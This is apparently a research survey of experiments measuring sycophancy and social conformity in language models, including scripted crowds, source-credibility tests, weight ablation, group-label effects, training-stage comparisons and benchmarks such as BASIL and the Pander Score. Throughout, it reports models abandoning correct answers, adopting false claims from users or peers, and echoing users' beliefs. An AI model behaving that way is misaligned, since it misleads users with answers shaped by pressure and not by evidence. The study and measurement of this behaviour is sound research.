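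Models sometimes take account of other people's views about investments. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 19 models 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) long. The first sentence of each report stated the analyst's rating (bullish, neutral or bearish). The researchers left this sentence in, removed it, or changed the rating, and asked the model for its own rating.

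GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the rating was missing and 94.6% when it was included. High agreement without the rating is expected because the rest of the report explains the analyst's view and 72% of the ratings were bullish. False ratings are a better test of the rating's influence. GPT-5.1 adopted them 33.5% of the time, although it had disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases when it saw no rating. The false rating must therefore account for at least 20.9 percentage points of that adoption rate. Across all the models, the adoption rate averaged 38% and ranged from 11% for Gemma 7B to 60% for Mistral 7B.

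It is less clear that following the analysts did harm. Hu and Zhao judged the ratings against later stock returns, and the analysts were right only 33% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 33.0% with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it, while several smaller models scored about six points higher with the rating. Removing every sentence that contained strongly opinionated words raised the best model's score to 37.7%. But 40% of the stocks counted as neutral, so a model that called every stock neutral would have scored higher still. The test shows that models follow an analyst's opinion, but it can't show whether they should, because neither the analysts nor the models could predict returns.

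### Why stating the accuracy matters

Most scripted-crowd prompts don't give the accuracy of the model or the other participants. A model may give up a correct answer because it misjudges how reliable its own memory or the other participants are, even if it would combine the evidence perfectly given the right figures. The same model could stick to a signal that is right 70% of the time in a trading game and give up a correct date when four strangers disagree.

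The experiments differ in which accuracies they state.

| Experiment | Accuracy of the model's own evidence | Accuracy of the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Stated | The model must infer what each trade reveals | Models nearly ignored the others |
| *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* | Stated | Stated | Confidence within about 7 points of Bayes' rule on average |
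| Kumaran and colleagues, first answer hidden | Not stated | Stated | The model gave too much weight to disagreement |
| Hu and Zhao | Not stated | Not stated | Models often followed the analyst, even when the rating was false |
| Most scripted crowds | Not stated | Not stated | Rates varied widely between models and questions |

One possible explanation is that models rely most on evidence that comes with a number. In the trading game, a model can turn a 70% signal into a value of 70 in one step, but it has to work out what six earlier trades imply. In the latitude task, the model is given an accuracy figure for the adviser but not for its own memory.

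This is a conjecture, because the experiments also used different models, questions and measures. Researchers could test it by asking the same factual questions each time and varying whether the prompt states the model's own accuracy on such questions, the others' accuracy, both or neither. If the conjecture is right, telling a model how often it is correct should make it harder to sway, even though the crowd's answers stay the same.

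## Weighing evidence or fitting in: two explanations of deference

A model that gives up its own answer may be treating other answers as evidence, even if it weighs them wrongly. Or it may be fitting in, which means agreeing because of who is asking, who is watching or which group it belongs to. Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in people, calling the two informational and normative influence. They could ask their subjects for their reasons, but models' explanations of their answers often don't mention the group.

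Researchers therefore look at what makes a model change its answer. If the model defers because it is weighing evidence, its answer should depend on how reliable the others are and not on the audience. If it defers to fit in, the audience and its relation to the group should affect the answer even when they have no bearing on the truth.

### The same claim from different sources

The best support for the weighing-evidence explanation comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, who tested four frontier models: GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and added a sentence backing a wrong option. To make the option tempting, they used the wrong answer that another model ranked as most plausible. They varied whether the claim came from the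 user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model had called itself.

Models adopted the wrong answer much more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a tool than when it came from the user, the opposite of what would be expected if they mainly agreed to please the user. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. Even a source with 20% accuracy deserves a little weight, since many of these questions have ten options and a guess would be right only 10% of the time. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor.

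Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when the user passed it on from a friend. This could be a small bias towards the user, though a user who has the question in front of them may also be better informed than a friend who heard about it.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found a less rational ranking in 13 versions of small open-weight models. They measured how much a sentence placed before the question shifted the log-odds of the answer it named. A professor's claim rightly had more effect than a claim from a stranger who is almost always wrong. But mentioning that B was one of the listed options had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. The sentence with the largest effect was a user's "I insist the answer is B", although insisting adds no evidence.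 Some of what looks like weighing sources may therefore be a response to any answer the prompt names, which would also fit Hu and Qu's results with unattributed text.

### Hiding the answer from the user

A user who states a belief is usually also the person who will read the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad separated these two roles by keeping the user's false claim in the prompt and changing only the audience. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both versions, they told it that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's claim shifted answers by about the same amount in each.

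Models could produce this result by ignoring the part of the prompt about the audience. The researchers therefore checked that the models could identify who would receive the answer. They also added a second decision to the same prompt, in which the option "RELAY" earned points only if the user received the response and "SAFE" earned a fixed number either way. When RELAY was worth 0.8 points and SAFE 0.4, for example, RELAY was the better choice only if the user received the response. The models could use the information about the audience when the task depended on it.

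The test is evidence against the idea that models adjust factual answers to suit the user who will see them. It doesn't show whether training for approval gave them a general habit of agreeing, because such a habit could continue when the user can't see the answer. The models were also told in the prompt that the user's reaction would not affect their score, which removed an obvious reason to please the user.

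### Less sycophancy, less useful updating

If agreeing with users is part of a general tendency to update on claims, then models that resist users should also resist better sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this with questions split evenly between those the model had first answered correctly, which were paired with a false claim, and those it had first answered wrongly, which were paired with a true one.

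| Model | Adopted the user's position | Adopted a credible source's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most claims from credible sources, even though half of those claims would have corrected a mistake. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they instructed models not to agree too readily with the user. The models followed users less, but they also followed experts and textbooks less, although the instructions did not mention other sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). In two open-weight models, where the researchers also tried altering the models' internal activity directly, the correlation was 0.90.

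The comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can resist every claim simply by starting with more confidence in its own answer. Suppose two models give a claim the same weight, so that it multiplies the odds of the answer it backs by 10 in both. If one model initially favours its own answer by 4 to 1, it switches, because the odds are now 10 to 4 against that answer. If the other starts at 50 to 1, it keeps its answer, which is still ahead by 5 to 1. This problem, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, makes the results from changing the instructions within a single model more informative.

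### Removing a thousand weights

The same team then looked for a shared cause inside two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and these models have billions of them. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers collected 512 examples in which each model gave up a correct answer after a user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
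2. They estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set each weight to zero. For a weight w, the estimate is −w multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to w, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability.
3. They made a similar estimate for ordinary answers, so that they could protect the weights that mattered most for those.
4. From the remaining weights, they set to zero the 1,000 that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy, about one in ten million.

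They chose the weights without using any claims from experts, textbooks or tools. If sycophancy had a separate mechanism, removing these weights should not have changed the response to such sources.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given up to users, original model | 57.4% | 51.3% |
| The same, after removing the chosen weights | 37.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, after removing 1,000 random weights | 57.4% | 50.8% |
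| Shift in log-odds towards a correction from a reliable source, original model | 6.14 | 24.86 |
| The same, after removing the chosen weights | 2.86 | 18.72 |

The models became less sycophantic and less responsive to good corrections. Their scores on general tests of reading, knowledge and coding changed little, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the original selection. The overlap was 85% and 70% when they used fresh examples of sycophancy, and about 1% when they chose weights for plain factual recall.

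This is strong evidence that following users and following other sources depend partly on the same weights. It is weaker evidence that those weights are used to assess how good a claim is. The researchers also tested users who only expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by an option. A wish is not evidence that an answer is true, yet Llama abandoned 57.7% of its correct answers in response, and Qwen 73.6%. Removing the shared weights cut these rates to 38.7% and 36.0%. The weights may therefore respond to any answer that someone suggests, whether or not there is a reason to believe it.

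The size of the shifts also shows that these small models weigh evidence poorly. A user's false claim raised Llama's log-odds for the claimed answer by 5.59 on average, multiplying the odds by about 270. On a question with four options, that shift would be right if the user were correct 99% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong option at random, but the prompt gave no reason to think the user was that reliable.

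Removing the weights did not consistently reduce flattering feedback on people's work or excessive validation in personal advice. Llama's rate of overly positive feedback was 49.4% before and 49.9% after, and Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. Flattery and sycophancy about facts may therefore have different causes.

### A vote between two fruits

An experimenter can isolate fitting in by asking a question with no right answer, since other people's opinions can't then be evidence of what is right. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models to take part in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They assigned the model a private preference for one fruit, told it that the few colleagues it had consulted all preferred the other, and then had it vote. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1,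 Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

They changed one sentence at a time to see what affected the vote.

| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named instead of secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The model will keep working with these colleagues | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues have seen the room and noted its colours and lighting | 5 of 6 |

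Only the last change gives the model a better reason to think its colleagues are right about the fruit. The other three alter the social consequences of the vote. GPT-5.1's conformity hardly changed with the named ballot but rose substantially when the vote counted in a review. The 70-billion-parameter Llama already conformed every time under a named ballot, so the experiment could not show whether a continuing relationship would have added anything. The 8-billion-parameter Llama never conformed more, even when its colleagues had better information than it did.

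Some conformity would be reasonable here, because a meeting that chooses a decoration for everyone should take other people's tastes into account. But that reason applies equally to secret and named ballots, so it can't explain the difference between them. A more serious problem is that the results rest on few prompts. The researchers ran each condition 120 times, but with most models they used settings that make the output almost the same on every run. A small change in wording could therefore move a model from never conforming to always conforming. The models also had no fruit preference beyond the one the prompt assigned, and they may have been imitating what an employee in such a meeting would do.

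Bito and colleagues also asked whether the two kinds of influence look different inside the larger Llama. They recorded its internal activity just before it voted and subtracted the activity under a secret ballot from the activity under a named one, which gave a direction for social pressure. They found a direction for information the same way, by comparing the activity when colleagues had seen the room with the activity when they had not. The two directions were basically different up to about the 25th layer, with a cosine similarity below zero (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They became much more alike in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output.

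This is weak evidence for two mechanisms. The inserted sentences were about different things, a ballot and a room, so they would probably produce different activity in the early layers even if the model used one mechanism to decide. The researchers, who describe this analysis as unfinished, examined one model and did not test whether changing the activity along either direction changes the vote. The weight-removal experiment is more convincing on this point because it altered the model and measured the effect on its answers.

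### Public agreement and private answers

Researchers can also look for social pressure by comparing what a model says in public with what it says in private. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) put 20 agents in a discussion of a group norm and assigned 16 of them a private belief against it. Across eight models, agents publicly went along with the norm at rates of 64% to 94%. Like the fruit vote, this experiment involves a matter of opinion and a belief supplied by the prompt.

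*Believed but Not Said* (2026) recorded each agent's public position and private answer in every round. Agents exposed to a persistent false factual claim often adopted it in private but rarely endorsed it in public. Most earlier experiments of this kind had found the opposite pattern, in which agents agreed in public but kept their own view in private. The 2026 result is hard to explain as an attempt to fit in, because an agent trying to fit in would show its agreement to the group.

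The two explanations can be hard to tell apart even when a model's answers before and after seeing its peers' comments are both known. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), nine models first decided privately, then saw ambiguous public comments from their peers and guessed the others' private views. The comments could lead them to abandon reliable judgments for a position that the group had not privately supported. Either seeking the group's approval or treating the imagined consensus as evidence could explain this change.

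### Groups with meaningless names

Soffer and colleagues found a kind of influence that neither explanation easily accounts for. They repeated their test of 12 open-weight models, but told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the seven participants who gave wrong answers as members of the same group or another one.

| How the groups were defined | Switched when the majority was from its own group | Switched when the majority was from another group |
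|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families, such as Llama and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Without group labels, the models switched 13.3% of the time. The colours were unrelated to accuracy, and the prompt said only that someone had assigned the model to Group Blue. Even so, being in a different colour group cut conformity by more than two thirds. Soffer and colleagues modelled the design on a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, in which people conformed 32% of the time without group labels, 58% with their own group and 8% with another group. Being with their own group raised conformity much less in the models than in people.

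Conformity rose to 21.4% when one participant from the other group gave the right answer against a majority from the model's own group. It fell to 5.2% when a member of the model's own group gave the right answer against a majority of outsiders. If the models were weighing evidence, support for the correct answer should have lowered conformity in both cases.

Conformity rose to 19.6% when the model was told that the majority had passed safety training or a safety audit, and fell to 6.2% when it was told that the majority had not. A safety credential could be a rough sign of a careful system, but it is little evidence of skill at logic puzzles. The credential mattered more than belonging to the same group. A model that was told it lacked the credential did not follow others who lacked it more often than it followed unlabeled participants.

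Soffer and colleagues argue that approval-seeking can't explain these results either. The other participants can't reward the model. A wish to please might explain why a model agrees more with some participants, but not why it agrees less with Group Green than with unlabeled people. And a model trained to please people should follow human majorities more than AI majorities, but the models did the opposite. The researchers suggest that models learned this pattern from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

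This argument works well against the idea that a model defers to win a user's approval, but less well against the broader idea that it defers to fit in. People often fit in by siding with their own group against outsiders, and a model could have learned that behaviour from human text without any motive of its own.

When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most of the group effects disappeared. They switched 6.7% of the time without labels, 8.1% with a majority from their own group and 5.6% with one from another group, and the differences were no longer statistically significant on average. The colours still had a small effect, with rates of 8.0% and 4.8%. Reasoning may help a model to disregard the labels. But it also makes many answers more secure, and a label is less likely to change a decision that isn't close.

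### Did training for approval cause sycophancy?

Many researchers trace sycophancy to preference training, the stage that uses people's ratings of answers. The proof by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia shows how this training can add sycophancy, but not how much the model already had. They also note that earlier evidence for the effect is mostly observational.

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. They start with a base model that has learned to predict text, fine-tune it on example conversations, and then apply preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models. The table shows the scores just before and just after preference training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

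| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user argues | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning. As the standard account predicts, the preferred answers in the training data leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones for all three models. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during fine-tuning as during preference training.

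Approval could still have influenced the three models indirectly, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other AI models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues can't trace that influence because the developers of those other models don't publish their full methods. The three models are also small, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. They distinguish between following a claim that comes with the question and giving up an answer when the user objects to it. All the base models they tested already followed claims and ranked sources in much the same order as their later versions did, so training for approval can't be the origin of that behavior. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave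 up its answers more often than its base model did.

The later versions were even more likely to switch if the user named another answer. They followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their own answer. OLMo-2 gave up all the answers it had held most firmly. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighs evidence should give up firm answers less readily. But a model that weighs evidence could also switch every time if it gave an objection more weight than any initial confidence, so rates near 100% can't distinguish the two explanations.

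Even giving in to a bare objection appeared before preference training. In the Tülu 3 models, it was most common after fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models also gave in often. Their simulated users supplied reasons and citations as the argument went on, so base models may give in to an argument but ignore a bare objection.

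Preference training therefore seems to contribute to sycophancy in these small models without being its main source. There is stronger evidence that the later stages of training as a whole make models tend to back down in conversation.

### Where the two explanations part

The main disagreement is over whether an audience matters. On factual questions, it made little difference whether the user would see the answer. In the fruit vote, a named ballot changed what most of the models chose. These results are compatible if social pressure has a small effect that shows only when nothing else settles the matter. Accuracy could settle the factual questions but not the fruit vote, since agreeing about a fruit doesn't make a model less accurate, as agreeing with a false claim would.

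Suppose an audience adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the group's answer, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. A model that was undecided between two fruits would give the group's choice 62%, and if it always picks the likelier option, it would vote with the group every time. A model that was 95% sure of a fact would still be 92% sure after the group disagreed, and its answer would not change. The same pressure would therefore seem to decide the fruit votes but have no effect on the factual answers. But some of the factual questions must also have been close, so a large audience effect would probably have shown up in the factual experiment.

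The experiments differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models that the user's approval would not affect their score, while Bito and colleagues told them in one condition that the vote would affect their performance review. The audience was a user in the first study and a group of colleagues in the second. The fruit vote also used mostly older models. These differences make it too early to conclude that models weigh evidence about facts and fit in on matters of taste.

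### An experiment that could decide

A better test would vary both the evidence and the audience within the same task. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* came close with evenly balanced legal cases, in which models mostly sided with the advisers over their own clue. The researchers took this as a possible sign of normative influence, but they did not vary who would see the answer, and a model that overrates advisers would also side with them.

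The urn game would be a good starting point. A model draws a ball that indicates A with two-in-three accuracy. Another participant draws an independent ball of the same accuracy and guesses B. A and B are now equally likely, so even slight social pressure could decide the answer. The experimenter would then change one feature of the prompt at a time.

| Change to the prompt | If the model only weighs evidence | If the model only fits in |
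|---|---|---|
| The other participant's ball is more accurate | More agreement | No change |
| The other participant will see the model's answer | No change | More agreement |
| The other participant is known to value disagreement and will see the answer | No change | Less agreement |
| The other participant guessed without drawing a ball | Less agreement | No change |

A model could both weigh evidence and try to fit in, so the experiment should also measure the audience's effect in terms of evidence. The experimenter could gradually make the other participant's ball more accurate and record when the model switches to the group's answer, first in private and then in public. Suppose the model switches in private when the evidence is evenly balanced, but switches in public when the evidence still favours its own answer by 1.5 to 1. The audience then has the same effect as evidence favouring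 the group's answer by 1.5 to 1. If the model switches at the same point in private and in public, the audience has no effect.

The prompt should not say that only accuracy counts, since that could hide the effect of approval. Running the same test on a matter of taste would show whether the difference between factual questions and the fruit vote remains when the models, audience and wording are the same. Running it on versions of one model from before and after preference training would show whether that training changes how much an audience matters to the model, which neither the private-grader test nor the fruit vote can show.

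## How tests separate deference to expertise from sycophancy

A sycophantic model and one that defers to expertise may both switch to the group's answer. To tell them apart, a test has to vary how strong that answer is as evidence and measure how much the model's confidence changes.

### Why a switching rate is not enough

Suppose a model answers a question with two options and gives its answer a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. It then learns that three peers, who answered independently and are each right 70% of the time, all chose the other option. Each peer's answer multiplies the odds of that option by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so together they multiply them by 12.7. Dividing by the model's original odds of 4 gives odds of about 3.2 to 1 for the peers' answer. The model should therefore switch to that answer and give it a probability of about 76%. If the peers are right only 50% of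 the time, their answers provide no evidence and the model should stay at 80%.

The table shows how confident four imaginary models would be in their first answer after hearing from each group.

| Model | Peers right 70% of the time | Peers right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 24% | 80% |
| Moves equally far for any three peers | 24% | 24% |
| Ignores peers | 80% | 80% |
| Responds correctly to accuracy, but also moves a fixed distance towards any group | 11% | 60% |

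The first two models behave the same with the 70% peers but differently with the useless peers. Counting switches still doesn't reveal the last model's fault, because that model switches exactly when it should. The fault is that its confidence falls from 80% to 60%, an entirely unwarranted shift of 0.98 in log-odds, from 1.39 to 0.41.

An experimenter can score this by fitting a line:

shift towards the group = a + w × shift that Bayes' rule warrants.

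Here w is the decision weight on the group's evidence, and a is how far the model moves when that evidence is worth nothing. The last model in the table has a w of 1 and an a of 0.98. A model with a w of 0.5 and an a of 0 would end at 53% after hearing from the 70% peers and keep its answer. It would be giving good evidence too little weight, though it might look independent. Testing with one group isn't enough to estimate both numbers, and checking that the relationship is a straight line takes at least three levels of accuracy.

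Switching also depends on how firmly the model held its answer, so Yao and colleagues measure the log-odds lead of the model's answer over the suggested one and how much a claim reduces that lead. In plain prompts, the median lead over the runner-up was 3.5 for the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama-3.1 and 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter chat version. Post-training made leads two to twenty times as large, usually with little gain in accuracy. A low switching rate may therefore reflect overconfidence, which also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

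Even a perfect reasoner gives up some correct answers. In the example, when the three 70%-accurate peers contradict the model, its original answer is still right 24% of the time. Most tests with scripted crowds keep only the cases where the original answer was right, so they count every justified switch as an error.

### The controls

A test that separates the two kinds of deference needs the conditions below. The right-hand column shows how confident the model in the example should be in its own answer.

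| Condition | Correct confidence |
|---|---|
| The model answers alone | 80% |
| Three independent peers, each right 70% of the time, disagree | 24% |
| The same three peers agree with the model | 98% |
| Three peers who are right 50% of the time disagree | 80% |
| Three peers disagree, but all repeat one source that is right 70% of the time | 63% |
| The prompt mentions the other option without endorsing it | 80% |
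| Three independent 70% peers disagree, and a different audience will see the answer | 24% |

When a model answers alone, the test also has to measure its confidence in the option that the peers will back. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models adopt a source's errors more often when the errors match answers they already considered plausible. A test that uses arbitrary wrong answers can therefore make a model look more resistant to peers than it is.

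A test must include cases where the crowd is right, or a model that ignores everyone will get a perfect score. This is why Hussain and Nielbo report Resistance and Receptivity separately. The peers should also be right as often as the prompt claims. If the prompt says they are 70% accurate but they are always wrong, a model that sees several rounds has good reason to stop believing the figure.

A useless source, one that is right only half the time, shows whether a model responds to accuracy at all. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with sources that contradicted the model and stated their own accuracy. Before any extra training, the model updated correctly for 67% of reliable sources but rejected only 52% of useless ones.

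Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples of resisting pressure and of updating on testimony. The correct response did not depend on the source's reliability, so the training could not reward telling reliable sources from useless ones. As they put more weight on updating, correct updates for reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but rejection of useless sources fell from 85% to 0%. When they instead made the correct response depend on the stated accuracy and the model's own confidence, the share of correct decisions rose from 64% to 84%.

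Comparing how a model responds to independent and copied answers shows whether it weighs the evidence or just counts the reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, each with a 65% chance of being right. If all six agree and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 41 to 1. If each source's three reports are copies of one another, the odds are only 3.4 to 1. The prompt contained all the figures needed to calculate these odds.

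An instruction to count each source once is correct when reports are copied, but it discards evidence when their errors are independent. In 744 cases with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction every time, and their answers got worse because they had been almost exactly right without it. GPT-6 Luna followed it in 165 of them, and its answers improved slightly. A test that used only copied reports would have missed the harm to the first two models.

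The bare mention measures the effect of merely seeing an answer in the prompt. Suppose that naming the other option lowers the model's confidence from 80% to 70%, a shift of 0.54 in log-odds. If three useless peers lower it from 80% to 60%, the total shift is 0.98, of which 0.54 comes from the mention and 0.44 from the peers' endorsement. This subtraction assumes that the two effects add on the log-odds scale.

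Finally, a test can change the audience while keeping the evidence the same, so any change in the model's answers is a social effect. Shapira and colleagues found almost no such effect on factual questions.

### BASIL: checking a model against its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues designed *BASIL*, first released in August 2025, for questions that may have no agreed answer. It compares a model's stated belief with what Bayes' rule implies from the model's other stated beliefs. The questions ask how an unfinished conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people would find a behaviour socially acceptable. The method has four steps:

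1. The model gives the probability of an outcome, such as two negotiators reaching a deal, and says how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome.
2. The researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the outcome should be given the evidence.
3. The model states that probability itself, with no one's opinion in the prompt.
4. It states the probability twice more, once when a named third party believes in the outcome because of the evidence, and once when the user does.

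Suppose a model estimates that a deal is 50% likely, and that a willingness to compromise is 60% likely if there will be a deal and 20% likely if there won't. By Bayes' rule, a willingness to compromise should raise the chance of a deal to 75%. The model's own estimate is 80% when it is shown no opinion, 84% after the third party's opinion, and 90% after the user's.

The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds between conditions. Here the third party's opinion shifts the model's log-odds by 0.27, and the user's shifts them by a further 0.54. This extra shift is the best sign of sycophancy, because the model should give roughly equal weight to the same claim from either person unless one of them knows more. The normative measure is the change in the model's error, which is the root mean square difference between its stated probabilities and the Bayesian ones. In this single case, the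 error grows from 5 percentage points to 15.

The table shows the average shifts for six models and for two fine-tuned versions of the smallest.

| Model | Shift after a third party's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
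| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B after BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B after BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Every model gave the user's opinion extra weight. Compared with a third party's opinion, the user's multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for the smallest model and by only 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Across all cases, the average error changed by between −0.03 and +0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. It necessarily rose when the model had already overreacted to the evidence and then moved further towards the user. When the model had underreacted, the same movement usually reduced its error. A model that said 65% in the example and 75% after hearing the user's opinion would reach the Bayesian answer by accident, which the researchers call a "compensatory distortion".

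The two fine-tuning methods train a model to answer consistently with Bayes' rule. BayesSFT uses 600 of the model's own most consistent answers, with the same target whether the prompt contains the user's opinion, a third party's or none. BayesDPO uses pairs of the model's answers, with the one nearer the Bayesian result marked as better. Both methods significantly reduced the model's Bayesian error.

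The effect on sycophancy is less clear. BayesSFT cut the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but raised the shift for a third party from almost nothing to 0.66, so the model treated the two people more alike partly because it followed the third party more. When the researchers asked each question five times, BayesSFT raised the total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34.

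*BASIL* can detect whether a model favours the user's opinion over a third party's, but it can't show how much weight either opinion deserves. Its Bayesian target is the same with or without an opinion, so it counts any movement towards an informed person's view as unwarranted. The main prompts also present the evidence as a known fact in the neutral version, but as part of someone's claim in the user and third-party versions. Comparing the user and third-party versions avoids this difference in framing, because only the speaker changes.

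### The Pander Score: reading confidence from ordinary replies

People seldom ask a chatbot for a percentage, so *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how much support a model's ordinary reply expresses for a claim, and whether that support shifts with what the user seems to believe. The study used 349 claims on subjects such as history, nutrition and the paranormal. For each claim, two language models wrote roughly 32 prompts from imagined users who believed it, doubted it or were neutral.

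Two judge models then read each prompt and each reply separately. They estimated what someone who wrote that text would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true. A price of 70 cents, for example, means that the text expresses 70% confidence. For each claim, the researchers fit the line

log-odds of the reply's confidence = α + β × log-odds of the user's confidence + error.

The constant α allows for differences in how plausible the claims are. The Pander Score is the average β across claims, weighted by the number of usable prompts and multiplied by 100. For example, if a model with a score of 20 replies with 30% confidence when the user's prompt expresses 20%, it would reply with 43% confidence when the prompt expresses 80%.

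The table shows August 2026 scores for one model from each of the eight developers tested. In the conversational prompts the user asks a question, and in the others the user sets a task that assumes the claim is true.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
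| Inkling | 18 | 45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the full test scored higher on instructions. In response to a request for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number. Some compliance is reasonable, as when a user wants talking points for one side of a debate. The researchers therefore kept only prompts where two other judge models were at least 90% sure that the truth of the claim mattered.

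They also removed prompts that gave the model new evidence, and chose public questions on which a user is unlikely to have information the model lacks. The correct slope should therefore be close to zero, which makes a high score good evidence of sycophancy. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that never changed its answer would score zero. The test doesn't vary the user's expertise, so it can't show whether a model would defer to a real expert.

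An average can also be near zero because opposite errors cancel out. Claude Fable 5 scored +17 on moral claims but −8 on disputed social science, where its replies expressed less support for a claim the more the user believed it.

Scores also depend on the models used to run the test. On conversational prompts, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts than when Gemini 3 Flash did. The rankings barely changed, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single score.

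### An expert's belief, an expert's wish and a speaker who is always wrong

The October 2026 study by Yao and colleagues comes closer to testing whether models respond to a claim's value as evidence, because it varies both who is speaking and what they express. In one sentence, a professor who specialises in the topic says the answer is B, and in another the same professor is "really hoping" that it is B. Only the belief is evidence, so a model that weighs evidence should respond to it more strongly than to the wish.

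Other speakers are almost always wrong. One is a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", and in another sentence the user admits to being just as unreliable. If the stranger is wrong 95% of the time on questions with four options and names B, a model should divide the odds of B against any other option by about 6. Yet in the main experiment, on 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, no sentence made a model less likely to choose the option that the sentence named.

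In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as merely mentioning the option. A professor's claim and the user's own opinion each moved the models about one log-odds unit more than the mention did. Later training widened both gaps to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left them roughly unchanged in Llama-3.1.

The researchers compared ten pairs of sentences, such as one citing a professor and one citing an unreliable stranger, in every family of models and on four sets of questions. The finished model ranked the two sentences in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore appears during the initial training on text, while most backing down after a bare objection appears later.

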